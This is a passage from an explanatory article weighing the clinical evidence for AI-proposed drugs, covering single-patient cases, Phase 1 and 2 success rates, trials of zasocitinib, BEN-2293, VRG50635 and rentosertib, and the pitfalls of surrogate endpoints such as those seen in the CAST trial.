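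All these studies are retrospective. According to the review of Mendelian randomisation, they did not single out programmes that had genetic evidence from the start, so it is unclear how much a company gains by choosing targets on that evidence. The review adds that the earlier estimates may be too low because they predate the wide use of newer methods. *ct-validation* (2026) notes that the figure of 2.6 rests partly on proprietary data that outsiders cannot easily check, and offers open software for repeating the analysis.

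An AI system may also have used the genetic evidence when it chose the target. Robin's search tools, for example, can access Open Targets, a public database that includes genetic evidence. If a system ranks a target highly because of a genetic link, a developer who later treats that link as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

### When one patient is enough

Doctors sometimes give an AI-proposed drug straight to a patient because it is already on the market and the patient has no other options. In 2025 a team led by David Fajgenbaum of the University of Pennsylvania reported such a case in the New England Journal of Medicine. The patient had idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a rare disorder in which an overactive immune system damages the organs. Treatments had failed and the patient was about to enter hospice care. An AI model scored about 4,000 existing drugs as possible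 treatments and ranked adalimumab first. Adalimumab is an arthritis drug that blocks TNF, a protein that drives inflammation. The patient went into remission and was still in remission almost two years later.

How strongly one patient's recovery suggests that a drug works depends on how likely the patient was to recover without it. Suppose that one in 100 of the drugs an AI system ranks first for such patients works, that half of patients recover on a working drug, and that 1% recover without one. A single recovery then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 50, which raises the probability from 1% to about 34%. If 20% of patients would have recovered anyway, the same recovery raises it only to about 2.5%.

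A few treatments have worked so clearly that nobody needed a randomised trial. Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes almost always died, usually within a year or two. When doctors began giving children insulin, their blood sugar fell within hours. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou and colleagues (2007) suggest that confounding alone is unlikely to explain an effect when treated patients recover at more than ten times the usual rate. A fast change is stronger evidence because there is less time for anything else to cause it.

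The Castleman case has some of this strength. The patient was close to death, and the remission was long. Fajgenbaum's team also found signs of raised TNF activity in other patients with severe disease, which plausibly explains how the drug could work. But Castleman disease can flare and subside, and an earlier drug may have contributed to the remission, since patients this ill often receive several treatments close together.

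Case reports are also selective, because doctors write up remarkable recoveries and seldom write up patients who tried an unlikely treatment and died. If 100 such patients each took a useless drug that an AI system had recommended, and each had a 1% chance of recovering anyway, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would recover and appear to have been saved by the AI's recommendation. Judging the ranking would require the results for every patient who received a drug because of it. The case is a good reason to give adalimumab to more patients with the disease and record what happens to all of them.

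For slow or variable diseases, a single recovery is very weak evidence that a treatment works. If one person with dry macular degeneration took ripasudil and kept their sight for two years, nobody could tell whether the drug had helped, because many untreated patients would also have kept their sight.

In a stable, long-lasting condition, doctors can learn more from one patient by running an N-of-1 trial. They switch the patient between the drug and a placebo several times, in random order, without telling the patient which is which. If the symptoms ease each time the drug starts and return each time it stops, the drug probably works for that person. An N-of-1 trial comes closer than any other design to measuring an individual treatment effect. But the drug must act and wear off quickly and leave no lasting change, so the design cannot test a cure, or a drug meant to prevent blindness or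 death.

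## Randomised trials of AI-proposed drugs: the record so far

In most diseases one patient's recovery proves little, so developers must test AI-proposed drugs in groups of patients. The best-known count of the results is a study from the consultancy BCG by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), which covered 75 AI-discovered compounds. Of the 24 that had completed Phase 1, 21 had succeeded, as had four of the ten that had completed Phase 2. Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025) cite the study's main figures in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

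The Phase 1 success rate is 88% (95% confidence interval about 68% to 97%). *Redefining drug discovery* gives the historical industry rate as 40–65%, so even the bottom of the interval is slightly above that range. If the count is complete and the comparison is fair, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Phase 2 success rate for AI-discovered drugs is 40%, but its interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The usual rate is about 28%, so AI-discovered drugs could be succeeding less than half as often as other drugs or more than twice as often. Even if their true rate were 28%, ten programmes would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

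Newer counts show a similar pattern. Roland reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three years, substantially higher than that of other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare. Industry-wide success rates did not change. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes an analysis, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, that found 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight Phase 2. Eight is fewer than the ten in the 2024 study, so the two counts must define their terms differently.

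A higher pass rate in Phase 1 would be valuable even if nothing else improved. Of 100 ordinary programmes, about 47 pass Phase 1 and 13 also pass Phase 2. If 75 passed Phase 1 and the usual 28% of those passed Phase 2, 21 would pass both. Roland points out that if AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase 1, a larger share would fail in Phase 2, and so far this has not happened. The argument is sound, but it rests on few Phase 2 results.

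### Does AI improve molecules but not targets?

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the common interpretation of these figures, which is that AI seems to be good at designing molecules, which Phase 1 mostly tests, but no better than people at choosing targets, which Phase 2 mostly tests. The claim about design is plausible, since software can predict properties that often cause trouble in Phase 1, such as how quickly the body breaks a molecule down.

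The second half goes beyond the evidence. In the largest group of programmes that Roland analysed, AI designed the molecule but did not choose the target. If such a drug fails in Phase 2 because the target was wrong, the AI did not cause the failure. Judging how well AI chooses targets would require Phase 2 results from programmes in which AI chose the target, and there are only a few of these.

There are other explanations for the high success rate in Phase 1. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, cite an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that AI programmes mostly rely on established biology and chemistry. If earlier drugs have shown that people can tolerate blocking a protein, the next drug against it is more likely to pass Phase 1.

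Familiar targets probably explain only part of the gap. Suppose that 65% of drugs against familiar targets pass Phase 1, compared with 40% of drugs against new ones. A group in which 80% of the targets are familiar would then have a pass rate of 60%, and a group in which 40% are familiar would have one of 50%. This ten-point difference is much smaller than the reported gap. Conventional developers also concentrate on familiar targets. Shaywitz cites Daphne Koller's finding that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline. Familiar targets should also help in Phase 2, at least where earlier drugs have worked in the same disease. If AI programmes do have more familiar targets, an average Phase 2 result is slightly disappointing.

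Companies' choices could matter more. A drug usually counts as a "success" in Phase 1 if it moves on to Phase 2, which depends partly on company policy. A large company with 50 programmes can drop a mediocre one, while a start-up with one drug and plenty of investors' money has a strong incentive to continue. Roland's comparison reduces this problem by matching companies on size, but AI companies may still have found it easier to raise money than others of similar size.

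The mix of diseases could bias the comparison with the industry average in the other direction, making AI look worse than it is. AI programmes are concentrated in cancer, which *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes largely to the abundance of data on one family of cancer targets. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, only 3.4% of cancer drugs that enter trials succeed, compared with 20.9% of other drugs and vaccines.

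### Programmes that stop for business reasons

In January 2020, DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, its developers stopped after Phase 1 even though it appeared safe. Whether it succeeded depends on whether success in Phase 1 means showing that people can tolerate a drug or moving on to Phase 2.

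Several other programmes are equally hard to classify. The biotechnology company Absci reported that its antibody ABS-101 lasted longer in the body than earlier competitors, but then decided not to fund further development and looked for a partner. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped an AI-designed immune drug to cut costs. By contrast, Schrödinger's cancer drug SGR-2921 clearly failed. The company stopped developing it after two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1.

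Companies rarely stop funding a drug with excellent results, so when a programme stops for "business reasons", its results were often not good enough to justify the cost. Excluding all these programmes would therefore overstate the success rate, though counting them all as scientific failures would understate it.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has the strongest trial results of any drug commonly described as AI-discovered. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps transmit the immune signals behind the disease. IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based calculations of binding strength that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016. Other researchers had already validated the target, so the drug's success reflects only the design of the molecule, and much of the credit for that design belongs to simulation rather than AI.

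Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two Phase 3 trials, one of which enrolled 1,108 people. According to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 study of oral zasocitinib in plaque psoriasis*, the drug met the main goals of both trials and all 44 ranked secondary goals. Statisticians normally test ranked goals in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, which prevents a company from testing 44 goals and reporting only the few that succeed by chance.

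A third trial compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. ChemXplore's *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head* reports that 606 participants were randomly assigned to take one of the two drugs once a day for 16 weeks, and that neither patients nor doctors knew which. The main goal was complete skin clearance.

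The table shows results after 16 weeks. The results for the first two trials come from PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026), and those for the third come from Stein Gold's *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026).

| Trial | Outcome | Zasocitinib | Other drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
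| First placebo trial | Clear or almost clear skin | 71.4% | 32.1% (apremilast) | 10.7% |
| First placebo trial | Completely clear skin | 33.4% | 2.9% (apremilast) | 0.7% |
| Second placebo trial | Clear or almost clear skin | 69.2% | 29.7% (apremilast) | 12.6% |
| Second placebo trial | Completely clear skin | 25.2% | 4.3% (apremilast) | 1.1% |
| Head-to-head trial | Completely clear skin | 36.5% | 13.9% (deucravacitinib) | – |

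In the head-to-head trial, the share of patients with completely clear skin was 22.6 percentage points higher with zasocitinib than with deucravacitinib. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 29 points. Zasocitinib therefore completely cleared the skin of roughly one more patient in every four or five than deucravacitinib did. The table shows that the share of zasocitinib patients with completely clear skin varied from 25% to 37% between trials, so comparing the two drugs across separate trials, rather than directly, could easily have given the wrong answer.

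Both drugs block TYK2, so the difference between them must come from the molecules or their doses. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, points out that zasocitinib blocks one important immune signal for more than 24 hours, compared with just under five hours for deucravacitinib. Zasocitinib is also far more selective for TYK2 over related enzymes. The trial did not test either explanation, and a single pair of drugs cannot show whether computational design produces better molecules in general.

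The most common side effects across the zasocitinib trials were throat and nose infections and acne. Acne was slightly more common than with deucravacitinib, but most cases were mild or moderate. The FDA's decision is due in March 2027, and European regulators are also reviewing the drug. IntuitionLabs (2026) found that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug. Approving zasocitinib would change that only if it counts as AI-discovered.

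### BEN-2293 and VRG50635

BenevolentAI, a British company, used its AI platform to look for targets involved in both the itch and the inflammation of eczema. It chose a family of receptors called Trk, which respond to nerve growth factors, and developed a cream, BEN-2293, to block them. The company tested the cream against a placebo in a Phase 2a trial. According to IntuitionLabs, 91 adults took part and treatment lasted 28 days. In April 2023 the company announced that the cream was safe but had not significantly improved either itch or inflammation, and it then cut 180 jobs.

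The trial's primary goal was to test safety, and its secondary goals were to reduce itch and inflammation. An analyst who counts every trial that meets its primary goal as a success would therefore include BEN-2293, although the drug gave patients no demonstrable benefit.

With about 45 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.6 standard deviations on a given measure, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. A drug's benefit is also harder to detect in trials of skin creams because the placebo is usually the same cream without the drug, which can soothe the skin by itself. The result makes a large benefit over 28 days unlikely, but it does not show that blocking Trk receptors has no effect.

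Verge Genomics used AI to analyse data from human tissue, partly because animal models have a poor record in brain diseases. The analysis pointed to an enzyme called PIKfyve as a possible target for ALS, and the company developed a drug, VRG50635, to block it. Verge then tested the drug in a Phase 1b trial, an early study in patients to check for side effects and signs that the drug works.

IntuitionLabs reports that the drug missed the trial's main efficacy goal. Verge had expected the drug to lower neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood, but the level rose. This is more worrying than no change, because the drug may have been harming nerve cells, though the rise could also have another cause, such as a change in how the body clears the protein. Bilodeau notes that the drug did not progress beyond that trial. Verge has since moved from developing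 its own drugs to working with partners.

The three drugs fit the common interpretation, since the success had a known target and both failures had targets chosen with the help of AI. But three well-known cases are not a representative sample, and rentosertib, which also has an AI-chosen target, did well enough in Phase 2 to enter Phase 3.

### What a failed trial can tell the developer

A positive trial implies that the target, molecule, dose, choice of patients and endpoint were all at least adequate. If the trial is negative, the result does not show which of these was at fault, so the makers of an AI system may retrain a part that was working well.

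| Possible fault | Evidence that would point to it | What the developer should reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The drug blocks the target fully in the diseased tissue, but the disease continues | How the AI system chooses targets |
| Molecule | Too little of the drug reaches the tissue, or it reaches the tissue but does not block the target | How the AI system designs molecules |
| Dose | The drug blocks the target only partly, and patients on higher doses do better | The dose, or the molecule if side effects rule out a higher one |
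| Patients | A group that the developer specified in advance benefits, but others do not | Who should receive the drug |
| Endpoint or trial size | The confidence interval includes a worthwhile benefit, or the measure responds too slowly | The design of the trial, for which the AI system may bear no blame |

The most useful extra measurement is target engagement, meaning how completely the drug acts on its target in the patient's tissue. Researchers testing an eczema cream can measure this in small samples of treated skin. They cannot sample the spinal cord of a living ALS patient, so they rely on less direct measurements of the drug and its effects in spinal fluid or blood. As a result, failures are hardest to explain in diseases such as ALS, where a good explanation would be most valuable.

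A rough calculation shows how much such measurements help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new target is right. If it is right, there is a 70% chance that the molecule reaches and blocks it, an 80% chance that the dose and the patients are suitable, and an 80% chance that the trial then detects the benefit. The trial therefore has only about a 45% chance of success even if the target is right. Suppose the chance is 5% if the target is wrong. After a failed trial, the probability that the target was right falls from 30% to about 20%, so the developer has learned little about it. If measurements had confirmed that the molecule, dose and patients were all suitable, the same failure would have lowered the probability to about 8%.

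Zasocitinib's results showed that blocking TYK2 can clear the skin completely much more often than the results of deucravacitinib, an earlier drug against the same target, had suggested. Testing a second molecule against the same target is one of the best ways to find out whether the first failed because of the target, but few companies will pay for this after a failure. Companies that depend on one drug may also lose the staff who could have analysed what went wrong.

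Some trials fail for reasons that have little to do with biology or chemistry. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites a study of 640 Phase 3 trials by Hwang and colleagues, in which 54% of the drugs failed, about 57% of them for inadequate efficacy. It also lists flawed designs, unsuitable patients, inappropriate endpoints and small samples among the reasons a trial may fail to show efficacy.

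### Missing and selectively reported results

All of these success rates depend on whether analysts can find the failures. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the data behind the 2024 count came from company announcements, not independent registries. Companies have an incentive to announce successes quickly and to drop failed programmes from their websites.

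The Phase 1 result is sensitive to unreported failures. If companies had left nine failures unreported, the true record would be 21 successes in 33 programmes, or 64%, which is within the historical range. Phase 1, where AI's record is best, is also the stage at which failures are easiest to hide, because the US law that requires sponsors to post trial results exempts it.

Companies also control when they release favourable results and in how much detail. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that Takeda announced zasocitinib's win in June without detailed data, then presented the figures at a medical congress in September. The full results supported the announcement, but a company with a weaker result could issue a press release without later presenting the data.

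Nobody knows how many AI-discovered drugs are in trials, because ClinicalTrials.gov does not record whether AI helped to discover a drug. IntuitionLabs cites one estimate of more than 173 programmes, about 50% more than the 117 in the conference analysis. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, put the chance of approval for AI-assisted drugs at about 8–12%, the same as for other drugs. That is a reasonable guess, but too few of these drugs have reached a regulator to measure the actual rate.

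### What a fair scoreboard would record

A fair record would list every programme before its first human trial, so that failures could not be left out later. Each entry would state what the AI system proposed, such as the target, the molecule or the patient group, and what people changed afterwards. Developers would also record the proposals they rejected. If an AI system suggests 500 targets and experts choose ten, the success rate of those ten reflects the experts' judgement as well as the quality of the system's proposals.

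The scoreboard would record separately, for each drug, whether patients tolerated it, whether it met a pre-specified efficacy goal, whether the company continued developing it and whether a regulator approved it. DSP-1181 and BEN-2293 would both be listed as tolerated, but DSP-1181 would be marked as discontinued and BEN-2293 as having missed its efficacy goal. Analysts could calculate success rates with and without the programmes that stopped for business reasons, so that readers could see how much excluding them changed the result.

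A company may describe a stalled drug as "ongoing" for years, so a count limited to finished programmes can miss failures that are not yet official. It is better to follow every drug that entered Phase 1 in a given year and report how many have succeeded, failed or remain unresolved after five years and after ten.

Each AI programme would need a comparison group of conventional programmes that started at about the same time, in the same disease, with the same type of molecule and a similar amount of earlier evidence for the target. The companies should also have similar resources. Matching cannot remove every difference, because companies that adopt AI may also have better scientists. A large company could make a fairer comparison by having its AI system and its own experts nominate targets separately, then choosing at random which nominations to develop.

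The main obstacle is that too few trials have been completed. An analyst would need about 240 completed programmes in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a Phase 2 success rate of 40% from one of 28%. Existing counts include only eight or ten AI programmes, so a reliable comparison is probably many years away.

The developer of an AI system that chooses targets could build a record faster by also publishing forecasts of the results of other companies' Phase 2 trials, including those with no connection to AI. Hundreds of results would arrive within a few years, and the developer would not pay for any of the trials. This would test whether the system can recognise a good target among those that people have already chosen, which is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

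## Short-term endpoints and long-term results in trials

Many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan or a laboratory value, because it responds within months, whereas differences in survival may take years to appear. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, so these trials show how a drug affects the surrogate, but that effect alone does not establish whether patients live longer or feel better.

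### How a surrogate can fail in a perfect trial

A drug can change a patient's outcome through the surrogate or by some other path, and the two effects may point in opposite directions. In the simplest case they add up:

effect on outcome = (effect on surrogate × effect of surrogate on outcome) + effect by other paths.

Suppose a drug lowers a blood marker enough to prevent 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, but also damages the heart and causes 30. Ten more patients per 1,000 will die with the drug than without it, yet a trial that measures only the marker will look like a clear success. Enrolling more patients will not reveal the harm, because the trial does not measure damage to the heart.

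In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which a surrogate can replace the clinical outcome. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the clinical outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve our prediction of how the patient will fare. For example, among patients with the same blood marker level, those on the drug and those on placebo must have the same risk of death. If their risks differ, some of the drug's effect bypasses the marker.

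This is a much stronger requirement than correlation, and it is hard to check because researchers need the clinical outcome data that the surrogate was meant to replace. Even with those data, comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not a randomised comparison, because the surrogate is measured after treatment starts. Patients who reach a good value without the drug may have had milder disease from the beginning. Statisticians therefore also look across many trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. Both kinds of evidence apply mainly to drugs like those already tested, since a new drug may have new side effects.

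### The CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, expecting them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and enrolled only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so every enrolled patient had already improved on the surrogate endpoint, the number of extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo.

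Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% with placebo. The extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. The drugs also added a new one, because they slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, which can set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart. Doctors could not have noticed this harm from individual patients, because sudden deaths were common in this group anyway.

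### Rentosertib's target and molecule

Rentosertib, the best-documented AI-proposed drug, now depends on a surrogate endpoint. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which progressively scars the lungs for unknown reasons. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), puts median survival at about two to four years after diagnosis. Two older drugs, pirfenidone and nintedanib, slow the loss of lung function. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Spagnolo and Maher, 2024) states that neither drug stops the scarring or improves symptoms or quality of life.

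*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the target. Its PandaOmics software combined molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of protein interactions, and the text of papers, trials and grant applications. The company limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could block. The software ranked a kinase called TNIK first among the remaining candidates. Earlier research had linked TNIK to several signalling pathways involved in scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

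A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Chemists made and tested some of them. The first compounds bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down quickly, so the team had to improve them. Getting from the search for a target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The candidate then went through a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

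Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase that Ren and colleagues tested. At higher concentrations it also blocks several others, most of which earlier studies had linked to scarring. If the drug helps patients, some of the benefit may come from blocking those other kinases, so a successful trial would not by itself prove that the AI system chose the right target.

### Twelve weeks of lung capacity

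The Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the developers, reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest single dose, 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). It fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 patients on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

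These intervals describe the change within each group. The drug's effect is the difference between the groups, 118.7 mL. Combining the two intervals gives a rough 95% interval of −10 to 250 mL for that difference, so the trial is compatible with a very large benefit or with none. The estimate is probably too high, because the developers highlight the best of three doses and the winner's curse applies to doses as well as to molecules.

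Lung capacity readings depend on how hard a patient blows, and a single bad reading matters in groups this small. An error of 600 mL in one of 17 patients shifts the group's average by about 35 mL. Two patients had readings that differed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, and the developers also analysed the results without them.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that seven of the 18 patients on the 60 mg dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. That gap could easily be due to chance, but it warrants caution. Quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, although measures of coughing improved at the 60 mg dose. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, four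 of whom were also taking nintedanib. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a similar trial planned for 60 patients in the United States, which would test whether the result holds in a different population.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the once-daily drug with placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. GeneOnline reports that it will run at 47 centres in China and that its main measure is the annual rate of decline in lung capacity. In Phase 2a, 22 centres took nine months to enrol 71 patients. If each Phase 3 centre recruits at the same rate, enrolment will take about 19 months and the last patient will finish in spring 2029. The main result will still concern lung capacity, because specialists generally consider trials that measure survival in idiopathic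 pulmonary fibrosis impracticable.

### The ageing clocks

In September 2026 Insilico used the same Phase 2a trial to make a claim about ageing. Ageing clocks are models that estimate a person's age, or risk of death, from molecules in the body. The team measured 2,841 blood proteins in 42 of the patients and entered the results into six clocks. *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) reports that all six estimates shifted towards a younger age in treated patients. On clocks designed to estimate age, the shift was about 2.7 to 3.5 years at week four. Öz attributes that figure to the group taking 60 mg once a day, but The Next Web attributes it to those taking 30 mg twice a day.

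The peer reviews of Zhavoronkov (2026), *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, are public. Of 54 comparisons between clocks, doses and dates, 21 were statistically significant. When the team randomly shuffled the patients' labels, an average of only 0.15 comparisons were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

A more plausible explanation is that the drug treated the lungs. IPF alters many of the blood proteins that the clocks use, so a drug that reduced scarring could make a patient's blood look younger without slowing ageing. Agreement among the clocks does not rule this out, because all of them would respond to a healthier lung. The chemist Michael Levitt told The Next Web that he found the agreement convincing because the models "share neither their features nor their training data". One peer reviewer disagreed, noting that the clocks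 share many proteins and were trained to predict similar outcomes.

Two other findings fit poorly with slower ageing. The estimated ages stopped falling after week four, although patients kept taking the drug. The 60 mg dose, which had the best results for lung capacity, had less consistent effects on the clocks than 30 mg twice a day. The company has suggested that steadier drug levels might explain the second finding, but only after seeing the data. After the reviews, the company removed or softened its claims that the drug slows ageing in people.

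*Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* explains that an aging clock can serve as a surrogate only if it responds to a treatment and also mediates the treatment's effect on clinical outcomes. A 12-week trial in 42 people with a fatal lung disease cannot show that mediation. No regulator currently approves drugs based on a change in protein-based age.

### Other drugs for the same disease

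Conventional drugs for IPF show how often a promising early result holds up. The table covers six prominent examples, not every drug tested.

| Drug | Earlier trial | Early effect on lung capacity | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients, 12 weeks | Smaller loss than placebo | 1,306 patients in two trials: no benefit and more deaths |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 28 weeks | Slower loss | 664 patients: no benefit |
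| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients, 48 weeks | 60% smaller loss | 356 patients: no significant benefit |
| Bexotegrast | 12-week results | Gain, against a loss on placebo | Stopped in 2025 over safety |
| Nerandomilast | 147 patients, 12 weeks | Almost no loss | 1,177 patients: both doses slowed the loss |
| Admilparant | 278 patients, 26 weeks | Smaller loss, but not statistically significant | About 1,255 patients: one of two doses succeeded |

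Ziritaxestat is the closest parallel to rentosertib. After 12 weeks in a small Phase 2 trial, patients taking it were about 95 mL ahead of those on placebo in lung capacity. In the two Phase 3 trials, the drug did not slow the loss of lung capacity over a year. In one of them, 8.0% of patients on the higher dose died, compared with 6.3% on placebo. In the other, 9.3% died, compared with 4.7% on placebo. Spagnolo and Maher suggest that the Phase 2 trial may have misled the developers because it was small and short. They also point to an interaction between ziritaxestat and nintedanib that nobody identified until Phase 3 had begun. Rentosertib's developers will need to watch for a similar problem, although nintedanib can harm the liver by itself, so liver damage in patients taking both drugs may not be due to an interaction.

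Zinpentraxin alfa failed for a simpler reason. A reanalysis of its Phase 2 data found that three patients with extreme readings had produced the apparent benefit. Two of the three patients with the steepest declines, more than 2,000 mL a year, had been on placebo, which made the drug look good by comparison. Without the outliers, the two groups declined at similar rates.

Pamrevlumab failed in Phase 3 even though its Phase 2 trial had also lasted 48 weeks, so a longer Phase 2 trial would not have prevented every failure. In Phase 3, patients on the drug lost 260 mL and those on placebo lost 330 mL, a difference of 70 mL that could have been due to chance. The higher dose of nerandomilast produced almost the same difference, 69 mL, but succeeded because its trial was more than three times as large. Pamrevlumab may have had no effect, or it may have been about as good as nerandomilast, which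 the FDA approved in October 2025.

Nerandomilast's 12-week result was a fair guide to its final effect only because its early advantage over placebo did not grow. At 12 weeks, that advantage was 88 mL among patients taking no other drug for scarring and 62 mL among the rest. After a year it was still about 69 mL. Assuming growth at the same rate would have led a developer to expect roughly four times as much. Oldham confirms that both doses met the main goal of the IPF trial but did not reduce a combined measure of flare-ups, hospital admissions for breathing problems and deaths. AJMC's *FIBRONEER-ILD* (2025) reports that nerandomilast did reduce deaths in a related group of lung diseases.

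Admilparant's result, announced in October 2026, is harder to interpret. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 60 mg twice a day significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but 120 mg did not. The company has not yet released the size of either effect. If the drug works, the higher dose should normally do at least as well, unless side effects or chance affected the result.

Two of the six drugs succeeded, compared with about 55% of Phase 3 programmes in general. Six drugs are too few to give a precise rate, but a chance of success between one in three and one in two is a reasonable starting estimate for rentosertib. Its 12-week result does not clearly distinguish it from the drugs that failed.

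The Phase 3 trial may also be too small. If it divides its 320 patients equally and their results vary as much as those in the nerandomilast trial, it has only about a 60% chance of detecting a 69 mL benefit. A negative result would therefore not rule out that rentosertib is as good as nerandomilast.

### A good predictor that is not yet a good surrogate

Falling lung capacity predicts death in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). Spagnolo and Maher describe an analysis by Khan and colleagues of 1,819 patients from ten IPF trials. Each 2.5% fall in lung capacity over three months was associated with a 15% higher risk of death. A fall of 5.7% over three months predicted death about as accurately as a fall of 10% over a year. The relationship held in both treated patients and those on placebo.

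The three-month change is therefore useful for telling patients what to expect. Prentice's stricter condition requires that a drug which improves the three-month figure has no important effect on survival by another path. Ziritaxestat is a reason not to assume this. A trial based on the three-month change would also need about twice as many patients as a year-long one, and might end before harms appeared.

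Companies still publicise 12-week figures. *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF* (McCrear, 2026) reports on 24 patients in an ongoing trial. Lung capacity improved in eight, fell by no more than 5.7% in 11 and fell further in five. The figures combine patients on the drug with patients on placebo, so they cannot show whether the drug had any effect.

### REC-994

The AI drug company Recursion had a similar experience with brain scans in developing REC-994, a drug for cerebral cavernous malformation. In this disease, clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed and cause seizures or strokes. Recursion found the drug with software that analysed images of cells lacking one of the genes behind the disease and looked for compounds that made the cells appear healthy again.

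Recursion tested REC-994 in a Phase 2 trial of 62 patients, who took one of two doses or a placebo for 12 months. The drug met the trial's main goal of safety. Scans showed that the total volume of abnormal vessels had shrunk in half of the patients on the higher dose, compared with 28% of those on placebo. With about 20 patients in each group, that gap is four or five people. Neither patients nor doctors reported a clear improvement in symptoms.

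Most of the patients entered a long-term extension study, in which the encouraging trends disappeared. Recursion stopped developing the drug in May 2025. The scans at 12 months may have differed by chance, or the drug may have had a real effect that faded. In either case, approval based on the 12-month scans would have given patients a drug with no demonstrated lasting benefit.

### Approval before the clinical outcome is known

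Regulators sometimes approve drugs on this kind of evidence. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the agency can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, where the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years.

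| Outcome after more than five years | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |
| Showed longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial | 20 | 43% |

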